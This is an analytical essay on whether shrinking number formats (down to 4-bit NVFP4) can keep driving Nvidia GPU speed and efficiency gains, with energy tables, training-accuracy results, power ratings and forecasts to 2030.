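In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. A multiplier circuit does the same with bits, so halving the number of bits cuts its size and energy to roughly a quarter. Three halvings, from 32 bits to 4, would then give a gain of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In a June 2026 lecture in Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally described the steps as 4×, another 4× and "almost" 4×. His total of 32 fits only if the last step gave 2×, and that is also the difference between his two breakdowns.

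The return is smaller partly because other parts of the calculation don't shrink as fast as the multiplier. The chip adds each product to a running total, which needs more bits than the inputs to stay accurate. Dally's 2023 slides give energies measured in an older 45 nm process: 3.1 picojoules (pJ) for a 32-bit integer multiplication, 0.2 pJ for an 8-bit one and 0.1 pJ for a 32-bit addition. The table's other multiplication energies come from the quadratic rule, and the running total is assumed to always have 32 bits.

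| Bits per input | Multiplication | Addition | Total | Gain from the last halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.1 pJ | 0.1 pJ | 3.2 pJ | – |
| 16 | 0.8 pJ | 0.1 pJ | 0.9 pJ | 3.6× |
| 8 | 0.2 pJ | 0.1 pJ | 0.3 pJ | 3.0× |
| 4 | 0.05 pJ | 0.1 pJ | 0.15 pJ | 2.0× |
| 2 | 0.013 pJ | 0.1 pJ | 0.113 pJ | 1.3× |
| 1 | 0.003 pJ | 0.1 pJ | 0.103 pJ | 1.1× |

In this example, going from 32 bits to 4 cuts the energy used for arithmetic by a factor of 21, while going from 4 to 1 cuts it by only about 1.5. Designers could save more by also shortening the running total. But arithmetic is only part of a chip's energy use. In a research accelerator that Nvidia built, it took 47 per cent, and most of the rest went on moving data. Even if arithmetic had used no energy, that chip would have been only 1.9 times as efficient.

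The energy needed to move a number is proportional to its bits, so halving the bits at best halves this energy. The same applies to memory traffic. When a language model writes an answer for a single user, the chip must read all the weights (the network's learned numbers) it uses for every token, or word fragment. Narrower weights speed up this reading in proportion to the bits saved, even if the multipliers don't change.

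Actual chips show similar returns from the latest halving. The A100 and B200 run 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit, and Nvidia says Blackwell Ultra, an updated version of Blackwell, runs it three times as fast. These ratios partly reflect how much of the chip the designers devote to each format. Epoch AI found that TF32, a 19-bit format, ran about five times as fast as FP32 on the same chip. This is far more than the difference in bits would explain, because special matrix circuits handled TF32.

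### How much the other factors have left

Complex instructions save energy by giving the chip more arithmetic to do for each command. On an older GPU, one multiplication and addition took 1.5 pJ, and fetching and decoding the instruction and its inputs took another 30 pJ. The V100's matrix instruction performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions for 110 pJ, plus the same 30 pJ. The total per multiplication and addition fell from 31.5 pJ to 2.2 pJ, a factor of 14, close to Dally's figure of 12.5. In his 2026 lecture he put the remaining instruction overhead at about 11 per cent. Removing all of it would make chips only about 1.1 times as efficient, so complex instructions can bring little further gain.

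Nvidia's form of sparsity requires at least two of every four weights to be zero, so the chip can skip half the multiplications. Keeping one weight in four would double the gain again. Dally (2022), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, suggested keeping 25 or even 10 per cent of the weights, and also skipping zeros in the activations, the values that pass between a network's layers. He warned that handling irregular patterns of zeros easily uses more energy than the skipped arithmetic saves. Sparsity can provide only limited gains because a network that loses too many connections becomes less accurate.

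Die size doubled because the B200 joins two dies, each the largest that chipmaking equipment can print. Nvidia can add more dies, but each one adds cost and heat. Dally's 5,000-fold gain in speed came with only a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, which implies a chip's power rose fourfold. He gives 300 W for the 2012 generation, so a fourfold rise would bring it to 1,200 W.

Manufacturing can also still improve, but not by much. The move from 28 nm to 4 nm gave a threefold gain, although the numbers in the names differ by a factor of seven. In 2022 Dally expected a gain of 2 to 2.5 times beyond 16 nm, and chips have since used part of that gain.

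### Bits left below four

A 4-bit format can be halved only twice before it reaches 1 bit, and each halving would cut storage by less than half because small formats need shared scale factors. The largest value in Nvidia's 4-bit format is 6, while the numbers in a network vary widely. Its NVFP4 format therefore stores an 8-bit scale factor with every 16 values, and the chip multiplies them by it. That makes (16 × 4 + 8) / 16 = 4.5 bits per value. With the same scale factors, a 2-bit format would take 2.5 bits per value and a 1-bit format 1.5, so going from 4 bits to 1 would reduce storage threefold rather than fourfold.

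Asked what comes after NVFP4, Dally said that chips could use "quite a bit less than four bits", though the next step would be harder than earlier ones. He added that arithmetic coding can store a symbol in less than one bit on average. It gives common values shorter codes than rare ones. This can save memory, but a chip would normally have to decode the values before multiplying them, so it does not reduce the arithmetic by as much.

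Rounding error grows quickly as bits disappear. For evenly spaced values between −s and s, Dally's slides give the average squared rounding error as

s² / (3 × 4ᴮ)

where B is the number of bits. Each bit removed quadruples it, so going from 4 bits to 2 over the same range increases it 16-fold.

Nvidia has already used two techniques to make 4-bit formats accurate enough to use. Clipping cuts off rare large values so that the available steps are closer together where most values lie. According to Dally, the best clipping point makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. Nvidia also scales small groups of values separately instead of a whole layer, which he considers worth roughly another bit. A 2-bit format with the accuracy of today's 4-bit one would need a further improvement about as large as the one from clipping. Logarithmic formats, which Dally also favours, would improve accuracy less. In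 his 4-bit examples, their largest relative error is 9 per cent, compared with 13 for floating point and 33 for integers. Their main advantage is that multiplying two logarithmic numbers takes only an addition.

Hardware can support a number format before the format becomes useful. The A100 could multiply 4-bit integers in 2020, at twice its 8-bit rate, but Dally's chart uses the chip's 8-bit figure and does not count a 4-bit gain until 2024.

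### Training and running models at four bits

Training is the harder test, because rounding errors can build up over trillions of tokens. Researchers measure the damage by comparing the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) with that of a model trained in BF16, a common 16-bit format. The first two rows below come from *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), and the third comes from Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The two larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters (mostly weights) for each token.

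| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Extra loss compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | under 0.81% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | under 0.4% |

All three models kept the last 15 per cent of their layers in higher precision than 4 bits, and Ultra also kept other layers in higher precision, including its attention and embedding layers. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into NVFP4, training became unstable after 300 billion tokens despite their error-reduction techniques. They also found that weaker training methods often looked better at first, and that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. A short successful test of a 2-bit format would therefore be weak evidence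 that it could train a large model.

The table compares the models in different ways, so the smaller gaps for larger models may not mean that they suffer less. Nvidia tested Ultra by switching copies of it to BF16 after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and training each for another 74 billion tokens. It did not train a second Ultra entirely in BF16. The gaps at the end were 0.33, 0.34 and 0.03 per cent, respectively. The copies kept everything the model had learned in 4 bits, so the test may miss damage that a short period of BF16 training cannot undo. The 0.03 per cent gap is also hard to interpret because training had become unstable in both formats by then. Switching to BF16 did not cure the instability, so the 4-bit arithmetic probably did not cause it.

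A slightly higher loss may not matter to users. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports switching a model from NVFP4 to an 8-bit format after 19 trillion tokens and continuing training to 20.6 trillion. The switch lowered the model's loss but did not improve its scores on practical tasks, so the version trained in NVFP4 throughout was released.

Running a finished model in 4 bits barely lowers its accuracy on most tests. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares BF16 and NVFP4 versions of Nvidia's models. On eight tests of multi-step tasks, such as fixing software, one model's average score rose by 0.15 percentage points. Its score stayed at 52.2 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, but fell from 24.4 to 22.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench, which involves work at a computer's command line. Scores rose on some tests and fell on others, so some of the differences are probably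 chance, but the Terminal-Bench loss is about a tenth of the original score.

The speedup in practice can be much smaller than a chip's specifications suggest. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* (November 2026) describes training the company's model Inkling 2 Small on chips that run NVFP4 three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic. Compared with using 8 bits throughout, its largest training runs were 8 per cent faster in the main phase and 20 per cent faster in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

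The company used 4 bits only in the expert layers, and only for the forward pass, in which the network makes its predictions. It kept 8 bits for the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights. The backward pass has two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass, and it is sensitive to rounding errors that are consistently in one direction, because they accumulate instead of averaging out. By Amdahl's law, a threefold gain that produces an 8 per cent overall speedup must have applied to only about 11 per cent of the original running time.

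Scaling laws for precision are one way to judge whether a narrower format is worth its errors. The 2025 paper Quartet links errors in the forward pass to less efficient use of parameters, and bias in the backward pass to less efficient use of data, so a low-precision model learns like a smaller one or like one trained on less text.

Suppose a 2-bit format runs 1.3 times as fast as a 4-bit one, as in the energy table, but the model performs as if it had a quarter fewer parameters. Restoring the lost performance takes a model 1/0.75 = 1.33 times as large, which cancels the speed gain. If the 2-bit format ran twice as fast, the advantage would disappear only when the loss reached half the parameters. The lowest practical number of bits therefore depends on the hardware as well as the network, and it may be well above one even if a 1-bit model can learn.

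### Formats in Nvidia's current and announced chips

Rubin went on sale in 2026, and 4 bits is still its narrowest format. The peak Rubin speeds below come from Nvidia's specifications for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs. The Blackwell Ultra figures come from Thinking Machines Lab. Speeds are for dense arithmetic, in petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations a second).

| Format | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin | Change |
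|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6× |
| FP8 | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5× |
| NVFP4 | 15 | 35 | 2.3× |

The gain in BF16 matches the growth in transistor count, from 208 billion in Blackwell (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) to 336 billion in Rubin. The larger gains at 8 and 4 bits suggest that Nvidia gave a bigger share of the chip to narrow formats, which it can do only a limited number of times. Rubin's matrix units also do twice as much work per step along one dimension of the calculation, according to *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* (Tom's Hardware). Rubin supports 6-bit numbers too, but processes them at the same speed as 8-bit numbers. A future 3-bit format might likewise save memory without speeding up arithmetic.

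Rubin's headline inference figure of 50 petaflops is for sparse computation. Comparing it with Blackwell's dense figure of 10 petaflops makes the new chip look five times as fast. The gain is 3.5-fold if both figures are dense and 2.5-fold if both are sparse.

Nvidia's announced plans still use 4-bit formats. Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, will have four dies and 100 petaflops of FP4 performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. It will be twice as fast as Rubin with twice as many dies, so each die will be no faster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* adds that the LP35, an inference chip also due in 2027, will gain support for NVFP4. Feynman, the GPU generation after Rubin, will stack its dies. Dally said in June that he could not discuss some changes to number formats because they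 would appear in upcoming GPUs, so a narrower format could still arrive before 2030.

### Three forecasts to 2030

Nvidia's Rubin is a first test of the growth rates. Growth of 2.03-fold a year from the B200's 20 petaflops in 2024 would give 83 petaflops in 2026, while the rate that excludes gains from number formats would give 46. Rubin reached 50, which is closer to the second figure. The dense figures are less clear, because Rubin's 35 petaflops falls between the 41 and 23 that the two rates would give.

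The forecasts below use Dally's measure, the peak sparse speed of one GPU, and start from Rubin's 50 petaflops in 2026. The third forecast is based on the steps that remain rather than on past rates. It assumes that manufacturing continues to raise speed 1.10-fold a year, engineers remove all the remaining instruction overhead, the number of dies doubles once, and nothing replaces 4-bit arithmetic.

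| Forecast | Growth per year | Growth from 2026 to 2030 | Peak speed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factors continue | 2.03× | 17× | 850 petaflops |
| All except formats continue | 1.52× | 5.4× | 270 petaflops |
| Steps left | 1.33× | 3.2× | 160 petaflops |

To keep contributing at their old rate, number formats would have to provide another 3.2× gain by 2030. If each halving of the bit width gives a 2× gain, that would mean going from 4 bits to about 1.3. The first forecast is therefore unlikely unless another design change replaces shorter numbers as a source of gains. The second forecast is also optimistic, because it assumes that complex instructions will keep adding 23 per cent a year even though almost none of their overhead remains.

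Rubin Ultra's 100 petaflops in 2027 would be almost exactly on the 2.03-fold trend. The whole gain comes from doubling the number of dies, so a forecaster who looked only at speed per GPU might wrongly conclude that nothing had slowed. In the third forecast, the gain over the remaining three years is only a factor of 1.6.

The next table changes one assumption at a time in that third forecast. The three format rows depend on engineers getting useful accuracy from 1-bit arithmetic, which none of the results above demonstrate.

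| Change to the third forecast | Peak speed in 2030 |
|---|---|
| No change | 160 petaflops |
| 1-bit format, with the returns in the energy table | 230 petaflops |
| 1-bit format, 2× per halving | 630 petaflops |
| 1-bit format, 4× per halving | 2,500 petaflops |
| Eight dies instead of four | 320 petaflops |
| One weight in four instead of two | 320 petaflops |
| Manufacturing and circuits add 1.26× a year instead of 1.10× | 280 petaflops |

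The result depends most on the return per halving. Even with the number of bits fixed at one, the result varies elevenfold between the low return in the energy table and the high return of the early halvings. The latest halving returned about 2×, and the energy table suggests the next will return less. A forecaster should therefore ask how much of a chip's time and energy still depends on the width of its inputs before asking how many bits remain.

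Dally said in Singapore that there was still room for "a bunch of doublings", but he spoke of doubling performance with every GPU generation, which is slower than the historical pace. At two years per generation, that would give 200 petaflops in 2030, between the second and third forecasts.

Efficiency is a better measure for buyers who are short of electricity, since extra dies do not improve it. Dally's 1,250-fold gain over 12 years averages 1.8-fold a year, or 1.36-fold without the contribution from number formats. In 2024 he expected about another tenfold gain from sparsity, number formats and less data movement. Chips would achieve that by 2028 at the old rate, or by about the middle of 2032 at the rate without formats.

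## Where the comparison with number formats holds and where it fails

Number formats and clock frequency were each one factor in a larger gain, and each raised a headline figure faster than useful performance. But their limits work differently, and AI chipmakers have more room for substitutes than PC makers had in 2004. Growth in rated speed will therefore probably slow, but it is unlikely to stall as completely as growth in clock frequency did.

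### Gains from several causes

Clock frequency rose through both faster transistors and shorter pipeline stages, and Dally's breakdown likewise treats number formats as one factor among several. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) removed most of the effect of format changes by comparing each format only with itself. They found that the FP16 speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs grew 62 per cent a year from 2007 to 2025. In their view, Huang's law nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress by mixing formats.

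Growth of 62 per cent a year would still be far faster than the growth in CPU clock speeds after 2004, so on this evidence the other factors look strong enough to sustain the trend. However, the series starts nine years before Nvidia added FP16 arithmetic, so it probably includes one halving of the number of bits, as well as the one-time gain from matrix units in 2017. Recent growth has been slower, with dense BF16 speed rising from 2.5 petaflops in the B200 to 4 in Rubin, or about 26 per cent a year.

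That figure understates what Nvidia's engineers could have done, because they prioritized narrower formats. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, attributes Rubin's 3.5-fold gain in dense 4-bit speed over the GB200 to 1.4 times as many cores, matrix units twice as wide and a 25 per cent higher clock. None of these required fewer bits, so rapid growth has continued for at least one generation without a narrower format.

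Nvidia made some of the space for 4-bit circuits by removing FP64 and 8-bit integer circuits, which it can do only once. A table in 3DTested's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* shows FP64 speed falling from 40 trillion operations a second in the B200 to 1.3 trillion in the B300 (Blackwell Ultra), while 8-bit integer speed fell by a factor of 15. In *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026) built FP64 matrix multiplications out of 4-bit ones, and on the B300 these ran up to 83 times as fast as the chip's own FP64 circuits.

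### Rated and delivered speed at 4 bits

On paper, moving from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of a B200 and triples that of a B300. The GB200 and GB300 combine these GPUs with Nvidia's own CPUs. The table compares the rated gains with measured ones:

- Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, tested the matrix units on their own.
- Nvidia trained two of Meta's Llama models, changing only the precision within each pair of runs.
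- The cloud provider Lambda ran its own training test, described in Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1*.
- The inference figures, for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · B200 · Precision Comparison* and its GB300 counterpart.

| Workload | Chip | Rated gain | Delivered gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix units alone | B200 | 2× | 2.0× |
| Training, 8 billion parameters (Lambda) | B200 | 2× | 1.13× |
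| Training, 8 billion parameters (Nvidia) | GB200 | 2× | 1.35× |
| Training, 8 billion parameters (Nvidia) | GB300 | 3× | 1.31× |
| Training, 405 billion parameters (Nvidia) | GB200 | 2× | 1.44× |
| Training, 405 billion parameters (Nvidia) | GB300 | 3× | 1.73× |
| Inference, DeepSeek R1 | B200 | 2× | 2.2–3.8× |
| Inference, DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 3× | 3.4× at one speed |

The arithmetic units do run twice as fast. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran's two tables of absolute speeds differ by a factor of two, but the ratio is 2.0 in both. Training speeds up much less. Nvidia's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports another test in which 4 bits were only 1.2 times as fast as 8, and Thinking Machines Lab gained 8 to 20 per cent on chips rated for a 3× gain.

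Amdahl's law explains most of the shortfall. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the results on both chips are consistent with about 62 per cent of the 8-bit running time benefiting from faster arithmetic. If a 2-bit format doubled the speed of that part again, the whole job would run only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as at 4 bits. For the smaller model, the share is 52 per cent on the GB200 and 36 per cent on the GB300, so something other than arithmetic probably limited the faster chip.

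The 405-billion-parameter run on the GB300 reached 42 per cent of the rated peak at 8 bits and 24 per cent at 4 bits. Mazumder and colleagues ran large matrix multiplications alone, using Nvidia's own software library, and even these reached only 48 to 52 per cent of the B300's rated 4-bit speed.

4-bit circuits speed up only part of attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to others. They speed up the matrix multiplications, but not the exponentials and sums the chip has to calculate between them. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports one test in which the B300 reached 2,945 trillion operations a second and the GB200 2,998 trillion, although the B300's rated 4-bit speed is 1.5 times as high. Nvidia has responded by speeding up the other calculations too. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*, Rubin calculates 16-bit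 exponentials four times as fast as Blackwell.

Inference is the main exception, because narrower numbers also save memory. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used inference program, reports that a related DeepSeek model needs four GPUs at 8 bits but two at 4 bits. The freed memory also lets each GPU serve more users at once. The gains in the table are not due to the format alone, because SemiAnalysis uses the best available setup for each format. At one speed, the 4-bit setup handled about 60 requests at a time, while the 8-bit setup handled about two.

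Software can also close part of the gap after a chip is on sale. Nvidia raised the GB300's speed in training DeepSeek-V3 from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations a second in three months, without changing the hardware. Programmers could recover much less of the speed lost to the Pentium 4's long pipeline. The comparison with gigahertz therefore holds well for training, but for inference a chip's rated 4-bit speed can understate the benefit.

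### A floor that forecasters can count

The end of format gains is easier to predict than the end of clock growth, because forecasters can count how many bits are left to remove from a four-bit format, while engineers in 2000 disagreed about the minimum length of a clock cycle.

Shorter numbers could stop giving a net benefit well before they reach the one-bit limit, just as heat stopped clock frequencies from rising before pipelines reached their minimum stage length. Rubin can already store weights in fewer bits than it uses to multiply them. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes a mode in which each weight is a 3-bit index into a table of eight values. A block of 512 weights shares one table, which brings storage to 3.125 bits per weight. The chip looks up the values and multiplies them as 8-bit numbers.

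This mode would reduce the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from about 1,490 GB in a standard 4-bit format to 1,090 GB, so they would fit on four Rubin GPUs instead of six. It would speed up reading the weights but not the arithmetic. Storage and arithmetic therefore have separate lower limits on bit width, and arithmetic may already have reached its limit at 4 bits.

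### An abrupt end, or a gradual one

Intel raised its clock speeds in small increments, so the slowdown was visible within a year or two. Each new number format usually has half as many bits as the last. If no useful format follows FP4, smaller formats will go from at least doubling rated speed in one generation to adding nothing in the next.

Users should keep gaining speed from narrower number formats for some time after the formats stop shrinking, because developers take years to adopt a format. In MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, Nvidia submitted the first 4-bit results one round after its 8-bit ones. The 4-bit runs were up to 1.4 times as fast on the same GB200 hardware, partly because of other software improvements. In the June 2026 round, Nvidia's engineers were still moving DeepSeek-V3's attention calculations from 16 bits to 8.

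### Limits that better methods can move

No design technique could change the 60 mV limit on leakage in conventional transistors, but the accuracy lost to rounding depends on how engineers choose the numbers and train the model. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found that a 4-bit format raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 8 to 9 per cent in two Mistral models, compared with about 2 per cent for an 8-bit format. Nvidia's Nemotron models lost little accuracy at 4 bits on most tests. The tests are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the loss depends on the method used as well as the format.

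This is the most important difference from the clock episode. It makes it unwise to predict firmly that 4 bits is the end, but it does not guarantee another step. Clipping and separate scaling for small groups of values have already given their main benefits. Rubin's lookup tables can put the eight available values wherever a block's weights cluster, but all 512 weights in the block must share them, while NVFP4 adjusts its scale for every 16 weights. Ibarra and colleagues therefore do not assume that the new mode will be more accurate.

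### Parallelism at full price

In 2005, most PCs had one core, so adding a second was an obvious next step. AI developers already use parallelism heavily. Rubin has 224 cores, a standard rack holds 72 GPUs, and cloud companies trained models on 8,192 GPUs at once in the June 2026 MLPerf round. Nvidia plans to link several racks into NVL576 and NVL1152 systems, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*.

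Neural networks are easier to split across chips than most PC software, so larger systems will keep raising the total speed available to one model. But while smaller transistors let Intel put a second core on a chip at little extra cost, a buyer who doubles the number of GPUs has to pay for and power all of them. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices of Nvidia's top GPUs rose almost 23 per cent a year. Adding chips can make up for the lost growth in total speed, but not in speed per dollar or per watt.

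### Rising power as a one-time lever

PC makers had little room to raise power once they reached the limit of air cooling, but data-centre buyers have accepted much higher power. The table uses 3DTested's power ratings, except for Rubin's higher figure, which comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*. The last two columns divide rated dense speed, in trillions of operations a second, by rated power.

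| GPU | Year | Rated power | Power per die | BF16 speed per watt | Narrowest format, speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 700 W | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.9 (8-bit) |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,200 W | 600 W | 2.1 | 8.3 (4-bit) |
| B300 | 2025 | 1,400 W | 700 W | 1.8 | 10.7 (4-bit) |
| Rubin, first rating | 2026 | 1,800 W | 900 W | 2.2 | 19.4 (4-bit) |
| Rubin, reported new rating | 2026 | 2,300 W | 1,150 W | 1.7 | 15.2 (4-bit) |
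| Rubin Ultra, planned | 2027 | 3,600 W | 900 W | – | – |

Sources differ on some power ratings. Del Sozzo and colleagues, for example, use 1,100 W for a version of the B300. They estimate that the power of Nvidia's top GPUs grew 8.6 per cent a year over the long run, but in the table it grows about 35 per cent a year from 2022 to 2026. Power rose about 13-fold from Nvidia's 171 W Tesla C870 of 2007 to the 2,300 W Rubin, compared with 7.2-fold from the first Pentium to the fastest Pentium 4.

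The BF16 column is a rough measure, because Nvidia has shifted chip area to narrower formats and a chip may not draw its full rated power in every format. Still, BF16 speed quadrupled from the H100 to Rubin, while speed per watt rose only about 1.2-fold at Rubin's higher power rating. Most of the speed gain in this format therefore came with a matching rise in power.

Buyers tolerate this because electricity is cheap compared with what the chips may earn. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, estimates that a gigawatt of GPUs uses about $850 million of electricity a year, which is less than 3 per cent of $30 billion, the lower of the two annual revenue figures he discusses. Liquid cooling removes the heat, and rack power could rise from 120 kW for Blackwell to as much as 600 kW for Rubin Ultra, according to TechRadar's *Megawatt-class AI server racks may well become the norm before 2030*.

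Power is nevertheless a one-time source of gains for anyone with a fixed supply. A site with 100 MW for GPUs alone can run about 83,000 B200s, or about 43,000 Rubins at their higher power rating. Replacing the B200s with Rubins would raise the site's rated 4-bit speed 1.8-fold but lower its rated BF16 speed by 17 per cent.

Unlike supply voltage, power has no physical limit that forecasters can calculate in advance. Its ceiling depends on cooling, grid connections and what buyers will pay. The cost of supplying power to each rack is also rising. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Feynman GPUs Push Power Semi Content 17 Times Higher vs Blackwell* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that power-management chips cost about $11,000 for a basic Blackwell rack and more than $33,000 for a Rubin one. If GPU power kept growing at its recent rate, one GPU would need about 7.5 kW by 2030.

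### What designers and forecasters expect after FP4

Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that gains from using fewer bits can continue, but Patel and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they saw no sign of Nvidia's pace of innovation slowing. Michael Kagan, Nvidia's chief technology officer, is even more optimistic. Sequoia Capital's *Nvidia CTO Michael Kagan* summarises his view as order-of-magnitude gains every year, for both chips and whole AI systems.

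These views are partly compatible, because whole systems also improve through memory, networking and software. Early results for Rubin depend heavily on the baseline. The cloud company CoreWeave reported ten times as many tokens per megawatt as on a GB200 system, at about 150 tokens a second per user, but the GB200 results were from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin with a GB300 running July 2026 software and found an advantage of about 2× up to 100 tokens a second and about 4× at 200. This is still rapid progress without narrower arithmetic, but it is well short of tenfold a year.

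Sparsity can also raise speed without using fewer bits. According to Ibarra and colleagues, Rubin can drop two of every four activations while a model runs, which doubles the speed of the next multiplication. Nvidia offered similar hardware for weights in 2020, but they say nobody used it because the model had to be retrained. The new version avoids retraining, but Nvidia has published no accuracy results for it. Feynman will add instructions that avoid moving unneeded zeros.

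Dally expects another tenfold gain in efficiency and describes a small Nvidia research chip that offers some experimental support. The chip performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations a second per watt, about six times Rubin's rated figure, but it did so at only 0.46 V, with half the input values equal to zero, and without the memory and networking of a full GPU. Designers could get part of that advantage by running more silicon at a lower voltage and clock speed, much as CPU makers did with extra cores, if buyers would pay for the additional silicon.

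### Signs to watch

The thresholds below are judgements, set close to current values so that one or two new chip generations can test them.

| Sign | Threshold | Level in 2026 | Public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic below 4 bits | A new GPU multiplies 3-bit or narrower numbers at least 1.5 times as fast as 4-bit ones | None from Nvidia | Nvidia's datasheets and programming manuals |
| Training below 4 bits | A model trained on 10 trillion tokens, mostly at 3 bits or fewer, loses less than 1 per cent compared with BF16 | Nemotron 3 Ultra met this loss level at 4 bits | Developers' technical reports |
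| Use of the rated 4-bit peak | A large training run exceeds 40 per cent | 24 per cent on the GB300 | Nvidia's published training results |
| Dense 4-bit speed per watt | Growth falls below 1.3-fold a year | 1.35-fold a year from the B200 to Rubin | Datasheets and Epoch AI's hardware dataset |
| Tokens per megawatt, with current software on both chips | A new generation gains less than 1.5-fold | About 2× for Rubin over the GB300 at moderate speeds | SemiAnalysis' InferenceX dashboard |

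Sub-4-bit arithmetic would count as another step for number formats only if it also proved accurate enough for training or inference. If neither Rubin Ultra nor Feynman offers it, forecasters should stop including gains from new formats in their growth rates for rated speed. If developers used more of the 4-bit peak, they would still be gaining speed from hardware they already own.

The two efficiency measures matter most for a buyer with limited electricity. If both fall below their thresholds while each GPU's power rating keeps rising, most of the remaining growth comes from higher power use, as it did for Intel shortly before clock frequencies stalled.
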